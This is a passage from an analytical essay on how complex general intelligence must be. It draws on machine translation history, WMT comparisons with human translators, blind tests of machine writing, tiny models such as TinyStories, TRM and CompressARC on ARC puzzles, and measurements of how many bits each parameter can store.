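The probability rises from 0.30 to 0.39, which fits the commenter's description of the evidence as weak. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 0.6.

| Chance of success if low complexity does not suffice | Probability that it suffices, after the success |
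|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 |

Someone who had always thought of translation as pattern matching would choose a figure near the top of the table and learn almost nothing. Someone who thought translation was AI-complete and general intelligence needed enormous machinery would choose a figure near the bottom, and couldn't fairly dismiss the success afterwards by saying translation was never very hard.

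Many successes may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. If ten successes were independent, each would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would raise the probability that low complexity suffices from 0.30 to 0.96. But programs that translate, summarise reports and draft letters all rely on the discovery that large networks can learn from huge amounts of human text. If that discovery guarantees success on all ten tasks, ten successes are as likely as one, and the probability stays at 0.39, its value after the first success. More realistically, the first success makes the others very likely. If each of the other nine then has a chance of 0.98 when low complexity suffices and 0.95 when it does not, the probability reaches only 0.46.

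Ten successes are stronger evidence that low complexity suffices if a single model achieves them all. Hanson expects people to keep finding good tools, so ten separate programs for ten tasks would fit his view. A single model that does ten tasks it wasn't individually designed for would be much more surprising if general intelligence needs many specially designed parts. If, for example, the chance of seeing such a model is 0.6 if low complexity suffices and 0.15 if it does not, then seeing one raises the probability that low complexity suffices from 0.30 to 0.63. A single model can also be described more briefly than ten unrelated programs and a switch to choose among them. AlphaZero fell short because it needed a separately trained network for each game. Language models come closer, since one network can translate, write essays and software, and complete some paid freelance projects.

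### From hand-built parts to general models

Early translation programs relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that people wrote. Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, criticized the "overestimation of statistics", but later programs learned from large collections of translated text. These statistical systems still used separate components to match words across the two languages, look up stored phrases, put them in order and check whether the result sounded fluent.

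In 2016, Google began to replace its statistical translation system with a single neural network that learned the whole task from examples. Human raters found about 60% fewer errors in its translations of simple sentences. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, said that about 500 lines of code replaced about 500,000. The code specific to translation did become far shorter, but the comparison exaggerates the total reduction because the new code relied on TensorFlow, Google's large machine-learning library. TensorFlow contains no French or Chinese grammar, and people also use it for images and speech, so it is reasonable to count it as part of the reference machine.

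The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, was also a translation system at first. Other researchers then trained transformers only to predict text, and found that the resulting language models could translate without being designed for it. Dranch (2025) reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that the specialised services Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below these general language models on every task in that year's main international comparison.

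Some of the saved complexity has since returned. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts language models to write a series of drafts, each refining earlier ones. Other models then compare the drafts in pairs and vote for the best. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a list of that year's conference papers, includes several systems in which AI agents translate and check one another's work. Hanson could point out that developers are again combining tools to get the best results, though the tools are general models and much of what developers add is instructions in ordinary language. These systems are still much simpler than the half-million lines they replaced, unless one counts the trained parameters.

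### Machines and professional translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has tested translation systems every year since 2006, and its 2025 round allows the clearest recent comparison with people. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 60 systems. Professional annotators judged translations for 15 language pairs, and for most pairs they marked each error and scored the translation.

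The organisers tried to make the test hard. They used recent texts so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, since a model could translate Bar-Hillel's famous sentence about the pen correctly from memory. For news, social media and speech, they used a program to estimate how difficult each text would be and kept the hardest ones.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, beat the other systems in 14 of the language pairs. The human translations were in the top group, whose scores are too close to separate statistically, for only six of the 15 pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine did reliably better than the professional translator.

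However, Kocmi said in SlatorPod's *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie* that the translators faced fatigue and time pressure and were not allowed to start from a machine translation and correct it. The result shows that machines can beat ordinary professional work, but not that they can beat the best a person can do. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which rescored some of WMT's 2024 translations, also found that machines surpassed the human version in accuracy. But different scoring methods ranked the systems differently, so the size of any lead over people is uncertain.

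Literary texts were the easiest to translate in 2025, although Bar-Hillel had thought they demanded the most from a translator. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because the English text was an amateur story from a fan fiction website and the organisers didn't have enough fiction to select the hardest passages. Speech was the most difficult, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Kocmi and colleagues also report trouble with non-standard writing, complex grammar, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender, which is the difficulty in Hofstadter's "his car and her car".

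The 2026 round was harder still, and systems also had to follow instructions about style, vocabulary and formatting. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes it as much more difficult than an expanded version of the 2024 test, which it says the best systems have mostly "solved". LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026) gives some of the systems' average ranks across the language pairs, where a lower number is better.

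| Model | Average rank in WMT's 2026 human evaluation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.8 |
| Qwen-MT-Lumen (specialised for translation) | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.5 |

The numbers in the smaller models' names are their parameter counts in billions. Smaller models mostly did worse, although Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat a model nearly four times its size. Developers can enlarge such a network by changing a few settings, so the table is evidence that good translation benefits from a large trained system, but not that it needs a long learning program. Teams had to submit their translations by early July, so the ranking omits models released since then.

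The 2026 results are less useful for comparing machines with people, because WMT (2026) planned to encourage translators to edit machine output and to have no human translation for many language pairs. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI judge's scores put edited machine translations first and translations that people wrote from scratch in the middle. This could be because a person and a machine together still do better than either alone, or because the AI judge gives lower scores to the freer choices people make when they start from scratch.

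AI judges can mislead. Proietti, Popel and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic scores may favour systems that use similar scores to choose among their own drafts. One 2025 ranking based on such scores put a system from the Chinese company Tencent first in every language pair but one, yet human judges placed it considerably lower.

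### Blind tests of machine writing

Readers often can't tell machine writing from human writing, and don't always prefer the human version. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated poems, and those who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

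Most of these readers weren't experts. Porter and Machery suggest that the readers preferred the machine's poems because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. Their preference is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT could do what Emily Dickinson did. Very small models can write coherent stories for young children, so fluency alone doesn't require a large model.

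Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon used more demanding judges in a 2025 study. Three leading chatbots and writers from creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 award-winning authors. 28 expert readers and 131 other readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the chatbots had only instructions and examples to work from, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for choosing the machine on quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. The other readers had mixed opinions.

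The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The experts had preferred passages by expert writers to the general chatbot's, but they now preferred the newly trained model's, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style. The extra training and the writing cost about $81 per author. The passages were 450 words long, so the test doesn't show whether a model can keep a plot coherent for 400 pages.

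People's writing is also more varied. A study in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* found that AI-generated literary text had a rich vocabulary and grammar, but AI-generated news and poetry did not. Different models also wrote more like one another, and their texts were clearly distinguishable from human ones. A reader who sees one passage at a time would probably not notice this sameness. It could still matter for general intelligence if it means that the models mostly recombine familiar patterns and would do poorly where no existing pattern applies.

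### Complexity borrowed from people

Language models learn from text written by humans, so a critic can object that a short program's ability to translate well after training on millions of human translations doesn't show that translation is simple. Much of the complexity may be in the data. A trained system can be described by giving its learning program and data, so its description length is at most their combined length. This limit is low for AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, but much higher for a language model because of its training data. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 600 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is 25 million times the size of *nanoGPT*'s code. Its parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at the same precision. Compression could reduce both figures, but nobody knows of a short program that would generate the text from scratch.

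There is good evidence that much of the performance comes from the data. The imitation experiment used the same model before and after the extra training, and training on the authors' books was enough to reverse the experts' preference. Where text is scarce, some systems again use handmade knowledge. For the 2026 WMT round, Machine Translate lists an entry for Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, that combined dictionaries and translation rules, and an entry for Belarusian that added a dictionary.

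Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs to know about toy boxes and playpens, and a trained model holds a great deal of such knowledge. But he wrongly assumed that people would have to collect it and put it into the machine in a usable form. Instead, a short program extracted it from text that people had written for other reasons. The trained system needs this knowledge, but the knowledge adds nothing to the length of the learning program.

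The usual reply to the objection is that people also borrow complexity from others. A translator learns languages from other people, and a writer learns from earlier writers. If we judge the human learning program by the genome and leave out what culture supplies, we should judge a machine's learning program the same way. This is fair, but people borrow much less. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* estimates that a child hears at most about 150 megabytes of language by the age of ten. GPT-3's training text was 4,000 times as long. The child also learns from sight and touch, but little of that input carries other people's thoughts in words.

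People also created the culture they learn from. The first writers had no texts to imitate, and the first translators had no collection of translated sentences. Human learning programs, running in many brains over thousands of generations, can therefore produce a culture as well as absorb one. Good translation and writing by a model trained on human text is evidence only that the model can absorb one. Evidence that it can produce one would have to come from work it couldn't have copied, such as a useful discovery or a new style that others take up.

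The two sides are measuring different things. The critic counts the trained system, or the learning program together with its data, and by that measure these successes took hundreds of gigabytes. The 2017 commenter had only the learning program in mind, since they wrote of low complexity together with "large datasets". A few hundred or a few thousand lines were enough for that program, if we treat the software libraries as part of the reference machine. But the program still has to be trained on more text than anyone could read, much as a newborn with a complete genome still needs a childhood to learn in.

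Nobody has shown that general ability requires all the borrowed text that developers have used. Much of that text is repetitive, and much of the rest records facts that no single person knows, such as the populations of thousands of towns. A person can be generally intelligent without knowing these facts, so general ability could require far less text.

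## Experiments with very small models

If general intelligence doesn't require most of the facts in a language model's training text, much smaller models might be enough. Researchers can test this by giving progressively smaller systems the same task and finding the size at which they fail. The smallest system that succeeds gives an upper bound on the minimum size needed for that task only, and the failures of smaller systems don't give a lower bound.

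### Stories in a child's vocabulary

In early 2023, language models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of consistent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether writing consistent English requires that many parameters, or whether these models failed because they also had to learn the huge range of facts in their training text. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. To vary the stories, they included in each prompt a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, and random features such as dialogue or a bad ending.

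Eldan and Li then trained small models on these stories and had each model complete about 50 story openings, ten times each. GPT-4 scored the completions out of ten. The three TinyStories models in the table all have eight layers but differ in width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
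| TinyStories, width 64 | 1 million | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories, width 128 | 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories, width 256 | 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

As the models shrank, their abilities failed at different sizes. Grammar held up best, while consistency with the story's opening collapsed between 2.5 million and 1 million parameters. Even the largest model Eldan and Li trained, with about 80 million parameters, was much less creative than GPT-4. Knowledge of facts depended more on width, and keeping track of the story more on the number of layers. A model with only one layer got some facts right but failed every test of consistency. In one test, Lily's mother refuses to let her have a dog, so Lily asks for something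 else. A model with 2.5 million parameters had her ask her mother for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

A model with a fifteenth as many parameters as the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 wrote more coherent English, mainly because its training text was simpler. GPT-2's results therefore don't show that coherent English needs more than 125 million parameters. But the comparison favours the small models, since the story openings in the test resemble the stories they trained on, while GPT-2 learned from web pages. GPT-4 was also judging text in a style it had helped to create. The upper bound of a few million parameters applies to simple children's stories and not to English in general.

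### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

Many experiments with small models use ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by moving every object one cell to the right. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and usually gets two attempts. Because each puzzle has its own rule, stored facts help less than the ability to learn from a few examples. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

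Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve these puzzles with CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random parameters for every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. The idea is close to Solomonoff's. A short program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, will probably use the hidden rule, so it should fill in that grid correctly.

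Searching through all short programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fix most of the program and adjust the numbers in it. The program draws some random numbers z and feeds them to the network, which gives a probability for each colour in each cell. Training then reduces the sum

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy}$$

The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a useful z, and the second is the number needed to correct the network's errors on the grids the puzzle shows. The missing grid adds nothing to the sum, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from its description of the others.

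In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had copied the dividing lines. By step 350 it had the right colours in most of the outer boxes, and by step 1,500 it had finished. Liao and Gu then examined z and found that 14 of its 18 parts held almost no information. The other four recorded where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is very like the rule a person would write down.

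CompressARC trained for 2,000 steps on each puzzle, which took about 20 minutes, and solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A standard image network trained separately on each of the same puzzles solved 0.75%.

Much of this difference comes from knowledge that Liao and Gu built into their network. It treats rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and it has special operations for shifting a pattern by one cell or carrying a value along a row. They used the training puzzles to help design it. Counting only the 76,000 parameters leaves out all of this, so any upper bound would also have to include the code. The network is also far from the shortest program. The sum L leaves out its parameters, which would take 76,000 bits even at one bit each. A plain list of the colours in four pairs of the largest grids takes only about 24,000 bits.

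ARC-AGI-1 may not require much general intelligence either. Liao and Gu list a brute-force rule search that solved 40% of a different set of its puzzles without a neural network.

### How the Tiny Recursive Model refines an answer

A small network can do more if it runs many times on the same problem. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HRM, a network of 27 million parameters built on this principle. It has a fast module for detailed work and a slow module that updates less often, modelled on brain regions that work at different speeds. After training on about 1,000 puzzles, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, a much larger language model from OpenAI.

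Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single network of two layers. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters in its ARC version. It keeps three things in memory: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and some working notes z. To solve a puzzle, it does the following:

1. It starts with a fixed initial answer and fixed initial notes.
2. It updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes so far.
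3. It updates the answer once, using the old answer and the new notes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 three times, which completes one round.
5. It runs up to 16 rounds, each starting from the answer and notes of the previous one.

The same network f does both kinds of update:

$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\quad\text{(six times)},\qquad y\leftarrow f(y,z)$$

The puzzle appears only in the first formula, which is enough for the network to distinguish updating the notes from updating the answer. Each round runs the network 21 times, so 16 rounds run it 336 times. The data therefore passes through 672 layers, although the model stores only two. This is another example of the tradeoff between a system's length and its running time.

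Training compares the model's answer with the correct one after every round, so the model learns to improve whatever answer it has. Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of the design at a time to see which parts mattered, using 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles for training and 423,000 for testing.

| Version | Parameters | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRM for Sudoku | 5 million | 87.4% |
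| Separate networks for notes and answer | 10 million | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer repetitions | 10 million | 79.5% |
| Two note updates and two repetitions per round | 5 million | 73.7% |
| No separate answer | 5 million | 71.9% |
| Learning only from the last updates in each round | 5 million | 56.5% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |

The larger networks did worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that with only 1,000 training puzzles, they fitted details that didn't carry over to new puzzles. The best size therefore depends on the amount of data, and a large network's failure here is weak evidence of how many parameters Sudoku needs. The separate answer may not be essential either. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a later design, the Simple Recursive Model, which replaces it with information about an earlier state.

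TRM also solved 85.3% of a set of large mazes, 44.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. But each kind of puzzle needed its own training run, and the version that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. As with AlphaZero, the learning program is fairly general, but each trained network handles only one kind of task.

### What produced the ARC scores

ARC Prize, which runs competitions on these puzzles, tested HRM on private ones. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the system to see what its score depended on.

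- **Fast and slow modules.** An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points, with no tuning.
- **Repeated refinement.** Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refining answers during training. A model trained this way did more than 15 points better even when it made only one pass on the test.
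- **Learning from other puzzles.** Leaving out all the puzzles except those in the test set lowered the score only from 41% to 31%.
- **Altered copies.** Training on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each puzzle helped a lot, but 30 copies were nearly as good as the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues used.

Other researchers also found little benefit from the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a version with no slow module performed similarly. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a 27-million-parameter transformer that used repetition but no hierarchy solved 51.4% of 500 Sudoku puzzles at its best.

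The most important finding for general intelligence is that HRM does most of its learning one puzzle at a time and carries little over to other puzzles. It trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will face in the test, which is fair because the test answers stay hidden. When it answers, it receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, without the examples, so it must have learned during training what the code means. It therefore can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

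TRM has the same limitation. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a released version of the model the wrong codes, and its score fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that each code may work like a stored program that the small network runs. The model also depended on trying 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking the most common answer. With a single attempt, it scored 29.25%. Further refinement during the test added little, raising the score from 38.25% after the first of four cycles to 40.5% after the last.

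The figure of 7 million parameters is also misleading because it leaves out these codes. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives every altered copy of every puzzle its own code of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, the codes come to about 490 million numbers, about 70 times the number of parameters in the network. A description of the trained system would have to include them, though they don't lengthen the learning program.

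A model that scores well on hard puzzles can still fail very easy ones. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM could fail a puzzle with only one empty cell. Their explanation is that the network doesn't reliably stay at a correct answer once it reaches one.

### Small networks on the newer ARC tests

Very small networks did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, but a larger one made considerable progress in 2026. The scores below come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. The parameter counts exclude codes like TRM's.

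| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | about 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Model trained from scratch, 2026 | 76 million | not reported | 35.69% |
| Frieder's system, 2026 | 176 billion | not reported | 87.22% |

ARC Prize gives CompressARC's result on ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the score of the 76-million-parameter model. Unusual designs may not be necessary at this scale. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that matched HRM and TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after an hour and a half of training on one gaming graphics card.

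The large system in the table uses a language model that writes and tests programs for each puzzle. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) attributes the system's score to many complementary choices rather than any single component. This gives Hanson's view some support, as do the newest translation systems.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with interactive games that have no stated rules or goals. CompressARC, HRM and TRM turn one grid into another and have no way to explore a game, so they would need a new design to take part. Language models can take part, and ARC Prize gave its first mid-year award for ARC-AGI-3 to a team whose small open model plays by writing and running code. By December, Frieder's much larger system had reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

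### Small language models that reason

Language models of one or two billion parameters can be very good at some kinds of reasoning. In November 2025, the Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. The original DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model more than 400 times as large, scored 70.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker scored about 47%, compared with about 71% for R1. The GPQA questions require much more knowledge than the contest problems, which need little beyond school mathematics.

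Such models depend heavily on larger ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger model R1. The smallest, also with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the same test when trained by trial and error on practice problems, and 72.6% when trained to imitate R1. VibeThinker started from a model trained partly on mathematics written by larger models, and the TinyStories models were trained on stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

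If a model with 1.5 billion parameters can do a task, that many parameters are enough for the task, even if another model taught it. But an estimate of the training computation or data needed has to include what was used to train the teacher, unless someone shows that the small model could have learned the same skills alone. CompressARC, HRM and TRM had no such teacher, which makes them cleaner evidence about learning, but their abilities are much narrower.

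### How many bits a parameter can store

One reason large models need so many parameters is that facts take up space. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much space by training models on facts they had generated themselves, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the facts contained. They found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits of memory. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

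Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which contains no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. They trained models of increasing size on increasing amounts of this data and measured how many fewer bits were needed to describe the data using each model's predictions. This reduction grew with the amount of data until the model reached its capacity, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise random labels, but notes that it measured how much the models did store rather than the most they could.

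Suppose a model has to know a billion unrelated facts of 50 bits each, or 50 billion bits in total. If each parameter stores b bits, the number of parameters it needs is

$$N=\frac{10^9\times 50}{b}$$

| Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for the facts |
|---|---|
| 0.78 | 64 billion |
| 2 | 25 billion |
| 3.6 | 14 billion |

These totals leave no room for grammar or reasoning. A model with a billion parameters could hold 40 to 72 million such facts at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, if it held nothing else. Stored in an ordinary file, all billion facts would take up 6.25 gigabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

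Any system that can recall a billion unrelated, incompressible facts of about 50 bits each must contain at least about 50 billion bits, whatever its design. This is one of the few lower bounds we can establish, but it applies only to recalling facts, and no person knows anything close to a billion facts of this kind.

Skills seem to behave differently from facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes the Densing Law, a trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given score on standard tests halves about every three and a half months. By 2026, a model with 7 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion from 2023. To see whether facts follow the same trend, Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily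 with the logarithm of model size.

Newer models were no better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. Li estimated an improvement of 0.0013 per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If facts had followed the Densing Law, the improvement would have been 0.0129 per month. Developers have therefore found ways to fit more skill into the same number of parameters, but not noticeably more facts. Some of the apparent gain in skill may come from training aimed at the standard tests, so the difference between the two trends could be smaller than it looks.

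### Removing what a model has memorised

If facts and skills use different parts of a network, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). The loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Once training has finished, a small change of size ε to the parameters w, in a direction v, changes the loss by roughly

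$$\mathcal L(w+\varepsilon v)-\mathcal L(w)\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where H is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the curvature is high, even a small change in that direction does a lot of damage.

Suppose there are 1,000 training passages. One direction in a model's weights stores a single memorised passage. Its curvature is 100 on that passage and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps a little with every passage and has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average is 1. The first direction matters less on average, even though the memorised passage depends heavily on it. The Goodfire researchers ranked the components of a model's weights by average curvature and removed those with the lowest values.

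The edited language model mostly stopped reciting passages it had memorised, while its other writing stayed fluent. One memorised text was a list of numbers that rose by ten each time, up to 197, and then continued 008, 018, 028. The edited model reproduced the list correctly through 008 and then continued 019, 029, 039, so it could still follow a pattern but could no longer reproduce the exact text.

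The edit also made the model worse at tasks unrelated to reciting text, namely recalling facts and doing arithmetic. It could still answer questions when given the relevant passage, and its logical reasoning was largely intact. The researchers suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on narrow, specialised directions in the weights. A model may do arithmetic partly with procedures that it uses for little else, which the method would remove along with the facts.

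### Karpathy's cognitive core

Karpathy, who wrote *nanoGPT*, has proposed building a "cognitive core", a small model that can reason but lacks most of the encyclopedic knowledge of today's models and looks facts up when needed. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that about a billion parameters might eventually be enough. He thinks today's models are large partly because their training text is so poor, and that they use much of their capacity to memorise it. If he is right, they are far larger than general intelligence requires.

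Several of the results above support the proposal. Storing a billion facts in a model takes tens of billions of parameters, while storing them in a file takes few resources. The Goodfire edit left mostly intact the abilities a core would need most, which are logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied passage. VibeThinker, which is about the proposed size, scored well on mathematical reasoning but poorly on scientific knowledge.

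The main objection is that skill and knowledge may not separate cleanly. The loss of arithmetic suggests this, though a core could use a calculator. Everyday knowledge is harder to replace. To understand Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen", a reader has to know roughly how big toy boxes are. A model without that knowledge could look it up, but only if it noticed that size mattered, and it would face the same problem in almost every sentence. Karpathy accepts that a core would need some knowledge. Nobody knows how much, and the answer could greatly raise or lower his estimate.

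The Goodfire experiment also started with a model that had already learned from a large amount of text. It shows that some reasoning can remain after the facts are gone, but a model might still need to see many facts to learn to reason. A larger model could do that learning and then teach the core. Karpathy expects developers to make a core this way.

How the core used its library would also matter. A person who looks up a chemical's boiling point is still using their own intelligence, and the same could be true of a core that consults an encyclopedia. But if the library contained worked solutions to most of the tasks, the system would be closer to a giant table of stored answers, and its description would have to include the library.

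At 16 bits per parameter, a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes. If a core of that size could learn about as wide a range of tasks as people can, the upper bound for a trained system would fall to 2 gigabytes plus its code. So far, models of this size that reason well do so mainly in mathematics and programming.

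## How complex the broadest AI systems of 2026 are

The leading models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can do a wider range of work than any earlier AI system. Apart from people, they are the closest thing to the strong and broad systems that Hanson wanted to use as evidence about complexity. They probably have trillions of parameters, and nobody has yet built a generally intelligent system with only a billion. How complex these models are depends on whether we count the code that people wrote, the parameters learned in training, or the computation.

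### How short a training program can be

Karpathy's *microgpt*, the 200-line program that needs no libraries, takes up about 8 kilobytes. It learns from a list of 32,000 first names and then invents new ones:

1. It turns each letter of a name into a number.
2. A network with 4,192 parameters reads the letters so far and gives a probability for each possible next letter.
3. The program works out how a small change to each parameter would change the network's error.
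4. It moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next name.
5. After training, it writes a name by drawing a letter according to the network's probabilities, adding it to the name, and repeating.

The error in step 3, or loss, is an average over the T letters of the text:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the network gives the correct letter a probability of one in eight, that letter adds 3 bits to the loss. The total loss is also the number of bits needed to store the text with the network's help, so training is a search for a network that compresses text well. The largest developers use the same loss in pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well a model compresses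 the information in text.

A model that only predicts text needs more training to become a useful assistant. Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, is about 8,000 lines of code, or a third of a megabyte. It pretrains a model, teaches it to hold a conversation, can train it further by trial and error on school mathematics, and lets users chat with it on a web page. Training takes about four hours on eight chips and costs about $100. Karpathy compared talking with the resulting model to talking with a kindergartener.

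A short program can therefore carry out every main stage of training, but that doesn't show that 8,000 lines are enough to train a model like Fable 5.2. Nobody has published a test of nanochat, or any program as short, using a leading laboratory's data and computing power.

### What the developers add

The leading developers keep their code secret, but the main additions are well known. They filter the training text and write software that spreads training over tens of thousands of chips and recovers when some fail. After pretraining, they train the model in many environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic score. They also give it tools, such as a web browser, and connect it to agent software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results.

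The software for running many chips is probably long, but it exists to save time, so it affects the minimum complexity only when running time is limited.

Filtering web pages can take few instructions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made its FineWeb-Edu collection in 2024 by having a language model grade about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It trained a small classifier on those grades, ran it on the remaining pages, and kept those that scored at least 3. Hanson's "complex detail" would be more like separate rules for history, chemistry and cookery. But this method depends on an existing language model, so any estimate of the total data and computation should include that model's training.

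Agent software can also be short. A 2025 version of SWE-agent, a program for fixing software bugs, has a core of about 100 lines and gives the model only a command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 65% of the problems in a standard test that uses real bugs. More elaborate software often helps, as the best ARC and translation systems of 2026 show, but most of the ability must come from the model if 100 lines are enough to connect it to a computer.

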